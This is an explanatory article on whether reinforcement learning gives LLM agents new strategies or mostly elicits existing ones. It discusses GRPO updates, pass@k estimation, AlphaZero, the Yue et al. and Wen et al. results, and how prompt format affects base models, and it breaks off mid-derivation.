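# Whether LLM agents need broader reinforcement-learning exploration to discover new strategies

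## Eliciting a strategy and discovering one

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, works through a task over many steps. The model reads the task, writes an action such as a command to run or a page to open, reads the result and writes the next action, until it marks the task as done or runs out of time. These agents repair software, search the web, program robots and play games.

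An agent may fail at a task because of its strategy, meaning its plan for which steps to take and in what order. Sometimes the model can already carry out a good strategy but doesn't use it, or doesn't use it reliably. Getting it to do so is *elicitation*, and a better instruction is often enough. At other times the model has never found a strategy that works. *Discovery* means arriving at a working strategy that the model did not produce within a stated number of attempts and that nobody gave it. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Researchers disagree about whether this training, as usually practised, leads models to discover strategies or mostly elicits ones they can already carry out. If it mostly elicits them, agents may need training that tries a wider range of behaviour.

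### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats the model inside an agent as a *policy*, a probability distribution over what to write or do next. The policy can produce plain text, which doesn't change the environment, or actions, such as a search query or a move in a game, which gather information or change the environment. After an action, the agent gets an observation, which usually shows only part of the environment. A coding agent, for example, sees the files it has opened and the errors it has caused, and has to guess the rest. One complete attempt at a task is called a *rollout*.

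Reinforcement learning changes the policy by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many agent tasks allow a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes without human judgement. For example, the program can run a set of tests and give 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

1. Sample several rollouts of the same task from the current policy.
2. Compute the reward of each.
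3. Compare each reward with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on this task.
4. Adjust the weights so that the choices made in better-than-expected rollouts become likelier and the choices made in worse ones less likely.
5. Go on to further tasks with the adjusted policy.

In the oldest and simplest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)\right]$$

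Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected reward, $\tau_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ rollouts, $R_i$ for its reward, $b$ for the baseline and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ for the policy's probability of making the choices in that rollout. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug and two of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so the update makes whatever the agent did in the two passing attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models, also scores each rollout against the others from the same task.

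If all eight rollouts fail, the average reward is 0, every difference from it is 0, and the weights do not change. With another baseline, the update may make the failed attempts less likely, but it still contains no example of what to do instead. So training has nothing to reinforce until a rollout succeeds, and whether one does depends first on the *base model*, the model before this reinforcement-learning run.

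*Exploration* means trying courses of action that the policy does not currently favour, to learn whether they earn reward. Language models explore mainly by chance, because they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by drawing from their own probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, names two common ways to adjust the amount of chance: a temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and an extra term in training that rewards the policy for staying varied. The survey also notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a task needs twenty right choices in a row and the policy makes each with probability 0.9, about one attempt in eight succeeds. At 0.5, about one in a million does. This calculation underestimates success on many agent tasks, because an agent that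 reads an error message can often back up and try again, but it shows why random variation in single tokens may never produce a different plan.

Developers can also improve an agent with *frozen weights*, leaving the model's parameters unchanged and storing anything learned as text or code outside the model. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, feedback and retries. A *skill library* is a store of written procedures or code that the scaffold adds to the model's context when they seem relevant. *SkillAlchemy* (Tong, 2026) describes skills as reusable procedures that give an agent specialised workflows and tool conventions at run time, without training.

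A skill may elicit something the model could have come up with itself, or it may supply something new. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) compared skills written by experts with skills that models wrote from the topic alone, and concluded that the expert versions are valuable largely because they include what the models leave out. An improvement after someone adds a skill is therefore poor evidence that the model already had the strategy.

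### Four cases

Strategy is different from *execution*, which means carrying out a strategy correctly once the model has chosen it or someone has supplied it. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug that sometimes puts yesterday's date on invoices for customers in Tokyo. A sensible engineer would reproduce the bug before changing any code. They would write a test that creates an invoice under the reported conditions, confirm that it fails, and then change the code until it passes. An agent that edits the date function on a hunch has not used this strategy, even if it is good at writing tests. An agent that first writes a test that passes whether or not the bug is there has chosen the strategy but failed to execute it correctly.

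To reproduce this bug, the agent must write a test, set the customer's time zone to Tokyo, and set the program's clock to 12:30 a.m. Tokyo time, when the server in London still has the previous day's date.

| Case | What the coding agent does | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the strategy reliably | Reproduces the bug first in nearly every attempt | Nothing; any remaining failures lie elsewhere |
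| Can execute it but seldom chooses it | Reproduces the bug in 3 attempts out of 100, yet does it well whenever the prompt asks | A prompt, a skill or ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Has the parts but does not combine them | Can write tests, change time zones and set clocks, but in 1,000 attempts never does all three in one test | An explanation of the combination, or training that reaches it |
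| Lacks a part | Cannot set the clock, because this company's software takes the time from an in-house tool that the model has never seen | Documentation, demonstrations or practice with the tool |

Elicitation applies when an agent can already use a strategy, such as reproducing a bug, but rarely does. Discovery begins when the model has the skills a strategy requires but never combines them. If the model lacks one of those skills, finding the right plan is not enough, because it must also learn to carry the plan out.

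One way to tell the cases apart is to give the agent the strategy. If it still cannot reproduce the bug, it probably lacks something the strategy requires. If it now succeeds, it already had the ability to carry the strategy out. In *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a robot-programming model succeeded in 342 of 350 episodes when given written strategies for seven tasks it had always failed. But what a success shows depends on how much the hint contains. "Reproduce the bug first" is a reminder. If the hint is "Set the clock to half past midnight in Tokyo and create an invoice", it includes the idea the agent failed to have, so success shows only that the agent can execute the strategy.

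Repeated attempts without a hint distinguish an agent that rarely chooses the strategy from one that never puts it together. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ rollouts (pass@k) is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 3%, this chance is about 22% for eight attempts and 95% for a hundred. An ordinary training run samples many rollouts over many similar tasks, so it will soon find such a strategy and reinforce it. When $p$ is one in 100,000, the chance is only about 1% for a thousand attempts.

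There is no sharp line between these two agents, because the probability of producing a strategy can shrink gradually. A strategy that looks absent after a hundred attempts may appear after ten thousand, so a claim of discovery means little without the number of attempts.

It is also hard to know which parts a commercial model already has, because nobody outside the company can search all of its training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on an invented grammar. The grammar has two basic operations, expanding a symbol into a string and contracting a string back into its symbol. A checker can classify every step the model writes as a basic operation, a valid shortcut, or a mistake, which makes new combinations easy to identify. However, rewriting strings is very different from fixing invoices.

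### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the hope of discovery

The expectation that reinforcement learning will find strategies nobody taught comes largely from board games. But DeepMind first trained the networks of AlphaGo, its Go program, on 30 million moves by human experts, until they could predict the human's move 57% of the time (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). AlphaGo then played thousands of games between its own networks and adjusted them by trial and error.

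In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators. After the match, a post on Google's blog put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

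The blog essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* uses the program's design to infer why AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, favoured a move that humans avoid. The network that quickly played out imagined games had learned from human positions, so the essay concludes that the move's high rating must have come from the network that estimated who was winning, which had learned from self-play. It adds that the search might never have tried the move, because the human-trained network gave it such a low probability. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it illustrates a point that also applies to language models, which is that finding a surprising strategy requires both trying it and recognising that it is good.

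In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained its successor, AlphaZero, without human games, starting from random play with only the rules. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then plays forward from the position, preferring moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few visits so far. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimate towards the game's actual result. The preference for rarely visited moves builds exploration into the algorithm, and the designers added random noise to the network's probabilities for the same purpose.

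AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. It also played in ways that human teaching discourages. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe how it gave up pieces early for a long-term advantage, and quote the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, who observed that moving the king to the centre of the board goes against shogi theory. Both the openings and the king move count as discoveries in the sense used here, because the model had to arrive at a strategy it did not have, whether or not people already knew it.

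But board games suit this method unusually well. The rules determine the result of every finished game, and a program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so even a beginner wins some games and can learn from them. A coding agent that fails a hard task a thousand times gets zero reward each time, so it has no successes to learn from.

### Starting from nothing and starting from a prior

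Exploring from scratch takes a lot of computation, even when it works. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games for AlphaZero. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a policy that learned from scratch to play Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon exploration that researchers use to test reinforcement learning. The network has 14 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Training took 20 billion steps of play, or more than 600 years for a person making one move a second, and the policy ended with 71% of the maximum return. It makes armour, casts fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon, two levels above the final boss.

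Cornelisse also measured how far an agent would get by chance. The game has 67 achievements, each rewarded the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. An untrained network, choosing more or less at random, played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It entered the dungeon in about 4 episodes and placed a stone in about 10. It never unlocked 53 of the achievements.

The trained policy reached many achievements because the game rewards small steps toward larger ones. The policy needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine stone, and each time it learns one achievement, random variation can lead it to others. Cornelisse calls this *reachability*, and it seems to be the crucial condition. If Craftax had rewarded only killing the final boss, the same learner would have received no reward.

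A language model, by contrast, has absorbed an enormous amount of human text and code before any reinforcement learning. This gives it a strong *prior*, a set of expectations about what is worth writing next. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, put the space of possible play in Go at around $10^{768}$ and the space open to a language model at around $10^{10{,}000}$. (A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000 tokens gives the larger figure.) The prior makes a first reward possible, because pretrained models write working programs every day, while random typing in a space of that size would never produce one.

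A different game gives some idea of what prior knowledge is worth. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose agents the goal of killing the dragon at the end of Minecraft. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon in a little over 27 hours. The comparison with Craftax is loose, because the agents controlled their players through an existing software library and the underlying model had presumably read a great deal about Minecraft. But that reading is the advantage in question, since an agent that already knows it needs a pickaxe does not have to discover this by chance.

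The same prior may also confine a model to behaviour it already has. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a narrow range of likely outputs, so training mostly samples and refines behaviour the base model already supports. For similar reasons, Yue and colleagues doubt that language models have had their "AlphaGo moment". They cite tests in which base models matched their trained versions once both got enough attempts, though other researchers dispute what this result means. A strong human prior does not rule out discovery, since AlphaGo had one and still found move 37. But AlphaGo also had a search that compared many continuations before each move and a trained estimate of who was winning, and the usual training loop for language models has no equivalent of that search.

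Which side is right affects how developers should spend a good deal of money. If an agent fails mostly because it does not use strategies it already has, developers should spend on prompts, skills and modest training runs, and a large budget for exploration would be wasted. If the strategies are missing, more of the same training will only refine behaviour that does not work. The question also matters for safety, because evaluators often test a model before further training, with good prompts and many attempts, to learn what it might be capable of. A careful test should give fair warning of later capabilities if training only makes existing strategies more reliable. But if training can build a strategy that appeared in none of the attempts, the test may miss it, and evaluators would have to test again as training continues.

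## Testing for new strategies by repeated sampling

The most direct way to test whether training gave a model new strategies is to compare it with its base model over many attempts. Researchers give both models several hundred attempts at each task. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training made the model more reliable but did not expand the range of tasks it can solve. If the trained model solves tasks on which the base model fails every time, training may have added something new. Most of these comparisons use mathematics and programming problems that a model answers in a single response, because a program can easily check thousands of answers.

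### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, depends on a model's true success rate, which researchers have to estimate. They could draw exactly $k$ attempts and see whether any succeeds, but that yields a single yes or no per task and the result is very noisy. They could also draw more attempts, take the share that succeed and put it into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, but on average that gives too low a figure. The standard method is to draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

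$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only failures. The estimate is the share of groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success. Suppose 2 attempts out of 10 succeed and $k$ is 5. There are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.78. The simpler formula, with a success rate of 0.2, would have given 0.67. The average over all tasks is the model's *coverage*, the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

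A model can lead at one value of $k$ and trail at another. Take a made-up benchmark of 100 problems:

| Number of problems | Base model's success rate per attempt | Trained model's success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 95% |
| 30 | 2% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 21% and the trained model 50%. With eight attempts, the scores are 47% and 69%. The two models score the same at 46 attempts, and at 256 the base model has solved about 90% of the problems while the trained model remains at 70%. Training made 70 problems much easier but left the model unable to solve 20 others that the base model could solve. A test with only one attempt per problem would miss this loss and show only that the score more than doubled.

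### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, in a paper that was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They compared each with a version that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained by GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They also tested two models with strong results on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The other benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For programming, they tested DeepCoder-14B and CodeR1-Zero, which was trained on 12,000 coding problems. For visual reasoning, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry diagrams.

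The trained models led at $k=1$ in all three domains, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many of them in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. The two models specialized for AIME led by up to nearly 30 points at $k=1$, and their base models also overtook them.

Longer training widened the gap. The researchers split a set of competition problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, then followed Qwen2.5-7B through a GRPO run:

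| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became more than four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but it solved slightly fewer of the training problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the test problems, its coverage (the share solved in at least one attempt) fell by about 5 percentage points, or about 43 problems.

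Some results in the same paper support its headline claim less well. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including GRPO and the older PPO. At $k=256$, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. These differences amount to only a handful of problems. The results seem to show that base models catch up with trained models, not that they always outperform them, but catching up is enough to cast doubt on whether the training discovers new strategies.

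Totals don't show whether training lost some problems and gained others, so the researchers also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

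A further check asks whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(q_1\,q_2\cdots q_m\right)^{-1/m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $q_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th token given the problem and the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is one half. For each of two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own solutions, so the trained model was writing the kind of solution the base model already tends to write.

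This is weaker evidence than the curves. Two problems are very few, and an average over tokens can hide the one token that matters. If the base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Now let a single token, perhaps the one that opens an unusual line of attack, have a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises only to 1.13, though the base model would almost never write that solution. (Experiments that intervene on single tokens can look at such moments directly.)

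The comparison with *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger teacher model, is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned this way from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve stayed well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. The curve of a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning did not. The distilled model serves as a control, showing that the test can detect when a model has become able to solve a wider range of problems. It isn't an example of discovery, since the teacher supplied the solutions.

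Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning could extend what a model can do, given larger models and more training data. Their conference slides report the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a reasoning model from June 2025 that was near the frontier at the time.

Other researchers have obtained different curves. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on several domains stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every $k$ tested. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The second result doesn't by itself contradict Yue and colleagues, because 32 attempts may be too few for the curves to cross. In the made-up benchmark, the trained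 model would still be ahead at 32 attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics checker usually looks only at the final answer, and a model with hundreds of attempts may get it right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model gave the correct answer to every one of them within 8,192 attempts.

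Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. Their programming results show the same crossing, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. They also read the *chains of thought*, the reasoning that models write out before an answer, for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, the base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain of thought. The trained model had also solved 25 such problems, and 23 of them had at least one. On AIME24, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found correct reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. The base model's late successes are therefore not all luck, although the AIME sample is tiny.

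Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the reading. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The formula stays the same except that $d$, the number of attempts that meet both conditions, takes the place of $c$:

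$$\text{CoT-pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the models Yue and colleagues had tested. The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their solutions.

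This is the best evidence against the view that training adds only reliability, but it has gaps. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the trained model's advantage was much less apparent because the base model also soon produced sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each chain of thought several times, tried strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts, and inspected difficult cases by hand, but they still list its fallibility as a main limitation.

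Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a share $p_c$ of a model's attempts reason soundly. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group and divides by the spread of the rewards, $\sigma$. For large groups, the expected scores are then

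$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound attempts and }\ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound ones.}$$

With $p_c=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts average 0.49 above this and unsound ones 0.21 below it, before dividing by $\sigma$, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. But the model must already reason soundly some of the time, because if $p_c$ is zero there are no sound attempts to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes elicitation of reasoning the model can already do, regardless of how the AIME results are interpreted.

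Dragoi and colleagues reduce the influence of lucky guesses with a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of a model's attempts succeed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on unfamiliar variants. The share of problems solved in at least a fifth of attempts rose from 14.9% before training to 22.7% after. At a threshold of four fifths, it rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. The measure gives low scores to lucky guessing, but also to a model that has a sound strategy and uses it once in 200 attempts, which is the case the test is supposed to find. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, partly to avoid rewarding flawed reasoning, and has the same drawback. To test for new strategies, it's better to keep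 $k$ large and check the reasoning.

### What "new" means after a finite number of attempts

Language models give every possible token a nonzero probability, so in principle the base model could write any solution. This might seem to imply that training can never produce anything new, and that a base model's success after 1,000 attempts proves nothing.

Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. They argue that training with millions of samples might find a solution that the base model reaches once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but almost certainly not one it reaches once in ten billion. The base models in their study succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, well within the range a training run can reach.

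"Impossible for the base model" therefore only means "not seen in $k$ attempts". Repeated failures do limit how high the success rate is likely to be. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true rate is probably below 1.2%, in the sense that a model with a higher rate would fail every time in less than 1 in 20 such runs. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A rate below either limit could still be high enough for training to find the strategy by chance.

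A model trained by reinforcement learning can appear to solve new problems only because its starting model was sampled too few times. For example, AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

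Pass@k depends on how a model samples its tokens as well as on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues let their models choose, at each step, only among the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, which excludes some solutions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that a wider pool of tokens, or a higher temperature, raised pass@k at large $k$, and advises caution in treating pass@k as a measure of a model's limit. A trained model might therefore score below its base model only because its outputs have become less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising a trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

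Training can produce new solutions even when the total number of solved problems doesn't rise. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some became solvable, but the overall score did not show the gain because a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and predicts that the losses fall on those it solves only rarely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also counts how many of the base model's unsolved problems a trained model can solve, and specifies that pass@256 measures the "observed" boundary.

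A base model that solves a problem in 0.5% of its attempts has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does, another 256 attempts would still have about a 72% chance of including a success, without any training. Counts of "newly solved" problems would therefore include some that the base model could already solve, so a fair comparison needs a fresh batch of attempts from the base model on the same problems.

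### Base models held back by their prompts

The test also goes wrong if the base model performs below its ability. Base models have not learned to follow a particular answer format, and a prompt that suits the trained model may not suit them. Any ability the prompt suppresses in the base model will then look like something that training added.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured one form of this problem. Many scoring programs look for an answer inside a box, a piece of typesetting code that mathematicians use to highlight a result. On a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes gave the base model no credit. Over 500 science questions, the accuracy gain from training was 30.6 points when scored with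 this program and 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with one that could read both kinds of answer.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to answer format. The share was almost zero on a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, and also on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers. The finding is a reason for caution about gains in pass@1, but it doesn't undermine the crossing curves. If a scoring program misses some of the base model's correct answers, the base model's true coverage is even higher than measured.

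A prompt can also keep a model from reasoning at length. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, studied this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that has already learned to "think" in a long passage before it answers. One prompt template leaves room for that passage, and another inserts an empty one, which turns thinking off. They trained the model on mathematics for 100 steps of GRPO and tested it under both templates, drawing 256 attempts at each of 250 difficult problems. They also picked 50 problems that the model, before GRPO, had failed in all of its first 64 attempts with thinking off. For these, they used the remaining 192 attempts and had a larger language model check the reasoning.

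| Model and template | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Hard problems with a sound solution in 192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
| Trained and tested with thinking off | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Untrained, thinking on | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| Trained with thinking off, tested with it on | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |
| Trained and tested with thinking on | 63.9% | 92.4% | 52% |

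With thinking off, training more than doubles pass@1 and raises the share of hard problems with a sound solution from 16% to 52%. The untrained model does about as well on every measure with thinking on and a longer answer allowed. With thinking on for both models, pass@256 differs by at most 0.4 points in either direction. Training still raises pass@1 by 2.6 or 7.2 points, depending on the run, and the trained models less often hit the length limit before finishing.

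Lin and colleagues think this reconciles the two earlier papers. On this account, Wen and colleagues are right that training greatly increases the number of problems for which the model finds a sound solution under a given prompt, and Yue and colleagues are right that the base model could already solve them. The explanation fits Qwen3-0.6B well. It fits Qwen2.5-32B, the model Wen and colleagues used, less clearly, because that model has no thinking mode to turn off, although a poor prompt might limit it in some other way.

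The experiment is also small, with one starting model of 0.6 billion parameters, one random seed and 100 training steps, all in mathematics. With only fifty hard problems, the difference between 50% and 60% is compatible with no improvement and with one of 20 points. The result does show that a large jump in coverage, even with the reasoning checked, can come from a prompt that held the base model back. Researchers who claim that training produced a new strategy should therefore compare the trained model with the base model under the best prompt anyone can find for the base model.

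### Solved tasks are not strategies

Even with good prompts, large samples and careful checks of the reasoning, pass@k counts solved tasks without identifying the strategies that solved them. The number of solved tasks can change without a change in strategies, and vice versa.

A trained model may solve new tasks with an old strategy. For example, a base model might always pick the right plan for a problem that takes 50 steps of algebra, but get each step right only 80% of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is about one in 70,000, so it will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. Coverage over 256 attempts then rises from nearly zero to nearly 100% because the model executes the same plan more accurately.

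A trained model can also learn a new strategy without any change in pass@k. For example, a base model might solve a geometry problem through laborious coordinate calculations, while the trained model uses a short argument from similar triangles. Both get the answer, so pass@k doesn't distinguish them, even if the base model would never produce the shorter argument in a million attempts. CoT-pass@k doesn't distinguish them either, since both chains of thought are correct. Yue and colleagues read their models' reasoning to check whether it was valid, not to classify it by strategy.

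An agent may also fail because it has too few rounds of interaction to act on what it has learned. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore uses a measure called pass@(k,T), which varies both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of rounds allowed, $T$. This measure also counts solved tasks, so researchers have to compare the attempts themselves to show that a model has found a new strategy. That comparison is easiest on tasks where a program can check every step.

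## Why reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what the model already does

Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. The training algorithm helps explain this, because an update can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts, and the policy being trained generates those rollouts.

### One GRPO update

For each task, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts and gives each a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. GRPO adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, but it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion,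 often 20%.

The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In a group of eight, this gives the following values:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
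| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success in a group of eight attempts gets the largest positive weight, so the formula strongly reinforces a rare strategy once it has worked. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The 20% limit also slows the rise of rare choices. One round of updates can raise a token's probability from 50% to about 60%, but a token that starts at 0.1% can rise only to about 0.12%.

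The chance that a group contains at least one success is pass@k with $k=G$, or $1-(1-p)^G$ for a success rate of $p$:

| Success rate per rollout | Group of 8 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.05% |

At a success rate of one in a million, training needs about 125,000 groups of 8 rollouts, or 1,950 groups of 512, to produce one success on average. Both come to about a million rollouts, so larger groups help only if the developer runs more rollouts in total.

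Real runs make far fewer attempts than that at any one task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on each task eight times, with 16 rollouts each time, for a total of 128 attempts per task. A strategy with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 12% chance of appearing in 128 attempts. At one in a million, the chance is about 0.01%.

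### What the model never samples

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards largely confines a model to the *support* of its base model, which is the set of outputs to which the base model gives a probability above zero.

The exact version starts from a common training objective, which rewards success and penalises the policy for drifting away from the base model. The policy that balances the two perfectly is

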